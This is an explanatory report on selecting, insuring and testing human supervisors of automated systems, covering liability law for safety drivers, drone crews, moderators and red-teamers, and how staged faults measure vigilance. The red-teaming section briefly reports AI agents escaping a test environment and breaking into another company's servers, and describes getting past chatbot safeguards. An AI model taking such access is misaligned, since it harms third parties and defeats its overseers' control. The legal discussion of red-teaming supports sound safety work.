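Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the car drives itself. The user-in-charge must still stay fit to drive and take over when the car issues a valid request. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to the regulator for how the car behaves. Giving the regulator false or misleading safety information can be a crime.

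The immunity is a good answer to the moral crumple zone, but it doesn't protect most safety drivers because it covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as safe enough to drive themselves. Someone supervising a less mature, unauthorised prototype is still its driver in law and can be prosecuted for careless or dangerous driving.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving creates the job of technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch off its self-driving function. A 2022 ordinance required technical supervisors to have training on the vehicle, a suitable driving licence, and either an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant subject.

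The German supervisor must respond when the vehicle signals a problem but needn't watch it constantly. This makes the duty much fairer, because a person can reliably do it, but it leaves nobody responsible for noticing what the car misses. The vehicle's keeper is liable for most injuries the vehicle causes, without any proof of fault, and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. The insurance rule is worth copying elsewhere. The requirement for an engineering degree is more doubtful, because it shrinks the pool of applicants and doesn't show whether they can decide quickly when three cars are waiting.

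Part 107, the US rule for small drones, makes one person, the remote pilot, "directly responsible" for the flight and gives them final authority over it, in almost the same words that Elish quotes from the rule for crewed aircraft. If a visual observer fails to report a helicopter, the FAA will probably look first at the remote pilot, who chose the observer and had to make sure they could do the job. The observer can still face a negligence claim. This division is workable because Part 107 limits each pilot to one drone, which the pilot can control directly.

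The proposed Part 108 would make the company mainly responsible, which suits drones that nobody flies by hand. A coordinator could still have to explain a collision, and fault might depend on where it happened. As Ryan describes the proposal, aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some places, but not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A coordinator who saw no warning of a light aircraft over farmland would have a good defence. Over a city centre, the company would have to explain why its drone didn't give way. Ryan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. Employers therefore can't yet assume the technology will prevent such disputes.

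### What Europe's AI Act demands of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets standards for oversight without making the overseer personally liable. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

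Hiring often overlooks the authority that Article 26 would require an overseer to have. An employer can show competence with a work sample and training with a certificate, but it can show authority only if the overseer can stop the system without a manager's approval. A company whose reviewers are excellent at spotting errors but need permission to correct them would probably not meet the requirement.

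The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, they will hardly apply directly to the four jobs here. The act leaves cars and drones mostly to their own safety laws, and ordinary content moderation and red-teaming aren't on its list of high-risk uses. Its article on real-world testing of listed high-risk systems does require overseers to have suitable qualifications, training and authority. A claimant injured in another kind of trial might cite the act as evidence of what a careful employer would do, though a court wouldn't have to agree.

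### Claims by moderators

Most lawsuits about moderators' work concern harm to the moderators themselves. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a US claim covering about 11,250 current and former moderators, many of whom had developed post-traumatic stress or similar conditions. The settlement averaged about $4,600 each before legal fees, with at least $1,000 due to everyone and more available to people with a diagnosis.

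The moderators worked for contractors, which probably made it easier to sue Facebook. US workers' compensation laws usually prevent employees from suing their own employer for negligence, and provide fixed benefits instead. These laws don't generally protect another company that controls how the work is done.

In Kenya, Meta has used the same arrangement as a defence, arguing that it never employed the moderators who worked for its contractor Sama in Nairobi and had no responsibility to them, according to Tech Policy Press. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued in 2022 over exploitation and damage to workers' mental health. About 185 others challenged the loss of their jobs. They also alleged that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire former Sama staff, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

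So far, the courts have mainly decided that they can hear the cases. A judge ruled against Meta on this in April 2023, and the company lost its appeal in September 2024, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Another judge later refused to pause the second case while Meta tried to take the matter to the Supreme Court, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. ABC News puts the sum at stake at $1.6 billion, while Mwananchi puts it at 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million.

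The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decisions to an unspecified date (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). In November, the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for affected workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026). Thirty former moderators have also sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

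A company that chooses the material, targets and software has more control over moderators' health than a contractor that provides the office. The company should therefore carry much of the responsibility, regardless of who employs the moderators. The Kenyan cases will help show whether courts agree.

### Who answers for a missed escalation

If a reviewer leaves up a threat and someone acts on it, victims will almost always sue the platform. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. In the EU, a platform can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't remove it quickly. A clear report from a user can give it that knowledge, so a reviewer who wrongly dismisses the report may expose the platform to a claim. Regulators can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Digital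 Services Act.

In a case before Kenya's High Court, three petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful content during the war in Tigray. One petitioner is the son of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor whom a group of men shot dead in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

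The claim is mainly about amplification, which a reviewer doesn't control. But a reviewer who understood the language and the conflict could have recognised the danger in three weeks. If a platform hires too few such people, it makes more sense to hold the platform liable for its staffing than to blame a reviewer who ran out of time.

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting raise the harder question of whether a company must protect strangers from a user whose account its staff have reviewed. OpenAI's staff had looked at the suspect's account, and managers decided not to call the police. Courts don't usually make people protect strangers from a third party. A 1976 California decision made an exception for therapists, who must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Claimants could argue that a company that assesses users' threats has taken on a similar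 duty. The company could reply that its reviewers aren't treating anyone and know much less about a user than a therapist knows about a patient.

If reading a conversation creates a duty to act, companies have a reason to read fewer conversations or to report too many people. But without such a duty, a company can ignore an obvious threat without being liable for the harm that follows. A duty to follow a reasonable written procedure might be a fair compromise, since it wouldn't punish reviewers for an honest misjudgment.

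### Legal risks for red-teamers

Safety drivers and reviewers risk liability for poor work, but even competent red-teaming can break the law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. An employee who tests the company's own model with permission faces little legal risk. An outsider who gets a public chatbot to produce forbidden content probably isn't committing a crime either, since the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021. Using the chatbot to reach another customer's files is much riskier.

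In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A later administration could change this policy, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing. Because the policy focuses on security, it may also not protect someone testing an AI system for racial bias or dangerous medical advice.

A developer can authorise tests only on computers it controls or has permission to use. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's permission couldn't make that access lawful. Anyone testing agents that can use the internet needs a written list of permitted targets and a quick way to stop the test.

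Some test outputs are illegal to possess. US law has no general exemption for a tester who gets a model to produce sexual images of children, even to prove that a safeguard is broken. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce such images. Red-teamers elsewhere should get specific legal advice before starting, because an employer's approval can't make the images lawful.

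Testers run into trouble with contracts more often than with criminal law. Most developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so an independent tester may lose an account in the middle of a project. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts, provided the testers follow agreed rules.

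One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The proposal addresses this by judging people on their conduct, such as whether they reported the fault responsibly and avoided harming users. A more serious limitation is that a company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. The promise would still remove the most likely threats to a tester: a lawsuit from the developer and the loss of access.

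OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that treat good-faith security research as authorised if it follows their rules, and have promised not to take legal action over it. They wrote these policies mainly for ordinary software flaws. Both have run separate programmes, with their own terms, for attacks on a model's safeguards, so a tester should check which programme covers the work before starting.

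### What applicants should ask for

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone's legal costs and any damages they owe. The ratings in this table are judgments based on the laws and cases above.

| Job | Personal exposure | Employer's exposure | Indemnity or insurance to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | High: prosecution, loss of licence, civil claims | High: vicarious liability, negligent supervision, loss of permit | Motor insurance that covers the driver by name or role, plus defence costs |
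| Visual observer | Low to moderate: civil claims, breach of Part 107 duties | Moderate to high, shared with the remote pilot | Drone liability insurance that covers the whole crew, since Part 107 doesn't require any |
| Flight coordinator | Uncertain until Part 108 is final | High under the proposal | Company insurance for a failure that affects several drones at once |
| Escalation reviewer | Low for decisions, high for their own health | High: fines, victims' claims, moderators' claims | Indemnity for decisions, and cover for psychological injury that continues after the job ends |
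| In-house red-teamer | Low within the agreed scope, high for illegal material or other companies' systems | Moderate to high: claims over faults it knew about | Written authorisation and indemnity for approved tests |
| Outside red-teamer | Moderate: lawsuits, loss of account, breach of confidentiality | Low to moderate for the developer | A safe harbour in the contract and a cap on the tester's own liability |

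Employees are usually better protected than contractors. California, for instance, requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur through their work, but the rule doesn't apply to independent contractors. A contractor should ask for the same protection in writing and check which party is promising to pay, the operator or the agency.

An indemnity can't keep a supervisor out of prison, and often can't pay a criminal fine. It also usually excludes deliberate misconduct, so an employer that believed a driver had been watching television on duty might refuse to pay for the defence. The contract should therefore cover legal costs until a court has decided what happened. It should also let the supervisor choose an independent lawyer, because the company's lawyers work for the company, whose best defence may be to blame the supervisor.

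Applicants should also ask for the right to see video, logs and messages after an incident, and for written rules on every device and secondary task. Four years after the crash, Vasquez and the prosecution were still disputing which phone she had been looking at and whether Uber had told her to look at it.

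## Checking supervisors after they are hired

Employers need to know which supervisors are likely to miss errors, and a hiring test can't show this for long because it measures how someone did on one day with one version of the software. Suppose a safety driver passed the test when the self-driving car tended to brake late for cyclists. An update fixes the braking, but now the car drifts where lane markings are faded. The driver may keep watching the cyclists, and no test from before the update could have shown how well they would notice the drift.

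### Probation, requalification and removal

New supervisors should work their first shifts beside an experienced colleague. AVSC suggests that a new safety driver may begin as a passenger or as the second person in the car. Experienced staff then check the driver's work in increasingly complex traffic. A flight coordinator could start with one drone in good weather while a colleague watches the same display.

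Probation should end after a set number of tests rather than a set number of months, because three months in which nothing goes wrong don't show how a supervisor would handle a problem.

AVSC also wants drivers to retake a written test on the car's current hardware and software, and to show again that they can drive defensively, but it doesn't say how often. British railways have treated a driver's test results as valid for five years, which would be far too long for a car that changes every week. A sensible rule would require a new test after any update that introduces a new kind of failure, and after a long absence.

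A driver caught watching television on duty should leave the car at once, without any need for statistics. Missing one staged fault is weaker evidence against a driver, because good supervisors miss some too. The employer can take people off duty on much weaker evidence than it needs to dismiss them, as long as it keeps paying them while they retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes similar EU rules, under which airport baggage screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they resume work.

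### How to stage a fault

Injected faults come without warning, so they test how well a supervisor pays attention on an ordinary shift. Engineers first choose which failures to stage, and recent incident reports are a good source of examples. For a flight coordinator, they might freeze one drone's position on the display while the drone keeps flying normally.

Then they have to make the test harmless. The software must intercept any command the coordinator sends to that drone, or a real aircraft could land in a field for no reason. A colleague who knows about the test should watch the real traffic and cancel the test if a genuine problem comes up. AVSC rules out staged faults on public roads, so car companies can use a closed course or a simulator instead, but drivers there will suspect a test. Scheduling whole shifts there, most of them uneventful, would reduce this suspicion but not remove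 it.

A computer should pick the time of each staged fault at random, and very few people should know it. Supervisors should still know that the testing programme exists and what the company does with the scores, or they will reasonably see the first test as a trap. Engineers also need to look for accidental clues, such as a display that flickers before every staged fault, because supervisors will learn to watch for them.

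The score should include false alarms as well as misses, because a coordinator who grounds a drone every ten minutes will catch many staged faults by luck. It should also include how long the person took and what they did. The system should tell them that the fault was staged as soon as the test ends.

The employer's response to a miss depends on its cause. Someone who wasn't looking at the display may need shorter watches, while someone who saw the frozen position and explained it away needs practice with that failure. If a coordinator noticed the problem but waited for a manager's permission, the company's rules are at fault, and it should change them. Someone who keeps missing faults after retraining might do better at work without time pressure, such as reviewing recordings.

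### What airports have learned

Airports have used threat image projection to stage faults for at least two decades. While screeners check passengers' bags, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them, usually between 1% and 4%. Screeners press a button when they spot a threat. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the machine displays a message when a screener catches a projected image, misses one, or raises an alarm when none was projected.

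In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the projections also did better in the covert tests. Screeners caught 79% of the real items on average. By a rough calculation from the published odds, a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the projections would catch about 85%.

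The projections are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate everyone's ability. The airport's average on projected images rose to around 90%, perhaps partly because screeners had seen some of the images before and partly because many looked fake. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. Screeners gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

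Projection also makes threats seem more common than they are. Real bombs are extremely rare, but at this airport about one bag in 35 contained a projected threat. This is partly deliberate, because people find more targets when they expect them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a rare letter T. They found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, or inserted a block in which half of the displays contained one.

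The benefit was narrow, though. In another experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained one of the letters, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. A car company that stages only braking faults may teach its drivers to look mainly for those. It should vary the faults but still assume that drivers will be worse at noticing the kinds it never stages.

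A catch rate measured during such a programme also applies only while the programme continues. If the company ends the staged faults to save money, its supervisors will probably become less alert, and it will have no scores that show the decline.

Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who raises an alarm and learns that the machine had not projected a test image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A flight coordinator could make the same mistake, so the message after an alarm that wasn't a test should tell them to treat the problem as real.

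### How many tests are enough

If a supervisor catches 18 of 20 staged faults, or 90%, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from roughly 68% to 99%, so they could be mediocre or excellent. A colleague who catches 15 of 20 may be just as good, because if two equally able people missed seven faults between them, the split would be at least as uneven as two and five about 40% of the time.

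An employer needs to see a supervisor catch 59 staged faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that the supervisor catches more than 95% of faults. Someone who catches exactly 95% has a .95⁵⁹ chance of doing this, or just under 5%. If the supervisor misses one, the number of tests needed rises to 93. Even a supervisor who catches 98% of faults has only a 30% chance of catching all 59. At one staged fault per shift, 59 tests would take about 12 weeks, and the software would have changed several times by then.

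The airport figures support the same conclusion. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. Each screener had to see between 93 and 189 projections in half a year for a reliability of .7, which is enough for a first indication. For a reliability of .9, which is preferable before a score affects someone's job, each had to see between 357 and 728. No screener saw that many in the last half-year. The required numbers rose as average scores improved, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

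An employer can learn about the whole group much faster than about any one driver. If 30 drivers each face two staged faults, it has 60 results within a few days. These can show whether drivers in general notice the failures that the latest update introduced, though not which driver is weakest. It makes sense to run this group test after every major update and to use individual scores mainly for coaching until each driver has enough of them to support a judgment.

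### Seeded cases and planted flaws

For escalation reviewers, the equivalent of a projected image is a seeded case, an old case with an agreed answer that the employer slips into the queue. A reviewer who decides 240 cases a day, 2% of them seeded, will see about 100 seeded cases in four weeks. The software must stop decisions on seeded cases from taking effect, so that nobody calls the police about a threat from last year. Seeded cases should replace other work instead of adding to it, and the employer shouldn't show reviewers additional violent videos just to test them.

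The closest experimental evidence comes from *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), which simulated breast screening with volunteers. In one version, two people checked each image. In the other, one person checked each image, and the researchers added extra targets, raising the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, the extra targets led to more hits and more false alarms, while the volunteers' ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same.

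If moderators react the same way, a queue seeded mostly with genuine threats will make them remove more harmless posts. The seeded cases should therefore contain about the same share of harmless posts as the real queue, and some of those harmless posts should look alarming.

An employer can test red-teamers by giving them a model with known flaws as an ordinary assignment. For instance, engineers might weaken the model's safeguards only for requests in Welsh, or only for requests inside a spreadsheet. Each flaw takes so long to find that a test can include only a few, so the results will be rough. If someone finds seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 35% to 93%.

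Planted flaws also can't show which supervisors would find flaws that engineers haven't thought of. When an outsider discovers a fault after release, the company should check whether its own team tried anything similar, and if not, why not.

### Cameras, breaks and a second person

AVSC recommends that companies monitor safety drivers and, depending on the system, sound a warning when a driver's eyes, head or hands are in the wrong place. If the equipment can't do this, AVSC recommends that the company review recordings regularly. AVSC gives no figures on how well such monitoring works, and Uber's experience doesn't provide any.

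Such monitoring would very probably have exposed the driver in Tempe, but it is less useful against a wandering mind. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, people missed 32% of the rare letters when there were no extra displays, and in more than 40% of those misses they had looked directly at the letter. Becker and colleagues also cite a study in which recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra difficulty of finding rare targets.

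Brain recordings might reveal more, but they aren't ready for this use. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) used scalp electrodes to classify changes in the vigilance of ten air traffic controllers, with up to 84% accuracy. Suppose a monitor were right 84% of the time for both attentive and inattentive supervisors, and a supervisor were inattentive for 5% of a shift. Only about 22% of the monitor's alarms would be genuine, and most people would soon ignore them.

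The evidence for frequent breaks is weaker than the firm limits in some industries suggest. European screeners may check X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 airport screeners who could continue for up to an hour with 19 who kept to 20 minutes. Over four months, the two groups caught 85.5% and 85.7% of the test threats projected into the images. Detection fell during a session only when screeners worked through images unusually fast. But the first group could stop when tired and averaged about 35 minutes, so the study doesn't show that everyone can screen well for an hour.

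In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), screeners in a simulated task also did as well over an hour without breaks as with them, although those who took breaks were less distressed. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that mammogram readers mostly improved during a session. The paper suggests this is partly because a tumour stays on the screen and readers can take as long as they need.

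A safety driver has neither advantage, because a fault may last two seconds and the driver doesn't control the pace. These findings support relaxing the limits for escalation reviewers sooner than for drivers. An employer could get better evidence than any rule from another industry by comparing how many staged faults its own supervisors catch in the first and second hours of a watch.

Two people checking the same work tend to miss the same faults, because a fault that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the other. A second person therefore helps less than if their misses were unrelated, in which case two people who each catch 80% of faults would together catch 96%. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which, if one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether a second searcher reduces the chance of missing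 rare targets.

People may also make less effort when they think somebody else is also watching for faults, which psychologists call social loafing. If two people each went from catching 80% of faults to catching 55%, together they would catch slightly fewer than one person who stayed at 80%, even if their misses were unrelated. Giving them separate tasks, such as watching the road and comparing the car's planned path with what is outside, reduces this risk. The employer should also score them separately on staged faults, so that neither can rely on the other's result.

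### Better people or a better job

An employer with a limited budget has to choose between hiring better supervisors and making the job easier. The better choice depends heavily on how much time a supervisor has to respond to a failure.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues put 20 people in a driving simulator for *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020). The car steered itself around bends at about 18 mph, then began to drift without an alert. The drivers took over and almost always stayed on the road. But the car drifted at least a little in every trial, so the drivers knew what to expect.

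Drivers would have less time on real roads. Mole and colleagues calculated that a car that stopped steering on a typical rural bend at 60 mph would leave its lane in 1.6 seconds. On a motorway bend, it would take 2.7 seconds. If drivers reacted one second later than in the experiment, as people taken by surprise might, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of these failures.

Each driver's responses also varied from one takeover to the next, which accounted for about 61% of the variation in how much time drivers had left when they took over. Differences between drivers accounted for about 35%. By a rough calculation from these figures, a driver one standard deviation better than average would gain only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds when a failure leaves two seconds to respond. An alert that made every driver react a second sooner would help far more.

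The airport evidence seems to favour selection. In the four-month study by Buser and colleagues, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as the length of the watch, the workload, the date and the time of day combined. However, all the screeners used similar equipment in the same quiet room, so the study can't show what a major redesign would achieve. An employer also has to identify the better screeners before hiring them, which is much harder than seeing afterwards that they differ.

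The screeners' average detection rates had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If applicants vary by the same amount, and the employer uses a work sample with a validity of .33, hiring the better-scoring half would raise the average detection rate by about 1.8 points. The table compares this gain with those from other changes. The gains come from different tasks, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

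| Change | Likely gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the top half of applicants on a work sample | About 2 points in the catch rate | Calculated from airport data |
| Hire the top fifth | About 3 points | The same |
| End a busy watch after 20 minutes instead of 30 | About 5 points at the end of the watch | Airport data by Meuter and Lacherez, cited by Buser and colleagues; no decline when the pace was slow |
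| Stage one kind of fault often | About 8 points for that kind, little or nothing for others | Students searching for letters, in Becker and colleagues |
| Add an alert that saves one second | Could prevent most lane departures on a fast bend | Model by Mole and colleagues |
| Halve the speed on the rural bend | 3.2 seconds to react instead of 1.6 | Geometry |

Good selection is still worth paying for, because a work sample costs little and its benefit adds to those of the other measures. But it can't compensate for a car that goes too fast for anyone to correct. Alerts work only for failures that the car or a separate monitoring system can detect, and lower speeds help with the failures that neither detects.

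Deploying cars more slowly also lets a company be more selective about drivers. If it needs 100 drivers instead of 200 from the same 400 applicants, it can hire the top quarter instead of the top half, which raises the gain from about 1.8 points to 2.9. The slower pace also gives engineers more time to fix faults before more cars go on the road.

### When nobody could do the job

Some supervision jobs are impossible as designed, and an employer should check for this before it blames the people it hired. It should stage a fault for its best supervisors when they are rested and have been told that one is coming. If they still miss it or react too late, better recruitment will not solve the problem. The display may not show the fault, or there may be too little time to respond, as when a reviewer has two minutes for a case that needs ten.

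If the best supervisors pass, the employer should repeat the test without warning, late in a normal shift. A large drop in performance would mean that people can do the task but can't keep it up for that long. This was probably closer to the situation in Tempe, where an attentive driver would have had time to respond, but Uber expected one person to stay attentive alone for a whole shift.

The required standard can also be impractical to verify. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and the company wants no more than one to go uncorrected in a million miles. Its drivers would have to catch at least 99.9% of the mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that a driver does better than that, the company would have to stage 2,995 faults and the driver would have to catch them all, which would take about 12 years at one fault per shift. A company in this position has to make the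 car fail less often, or less dangerously, before it relies on a driver to catch the remaining mistakes.
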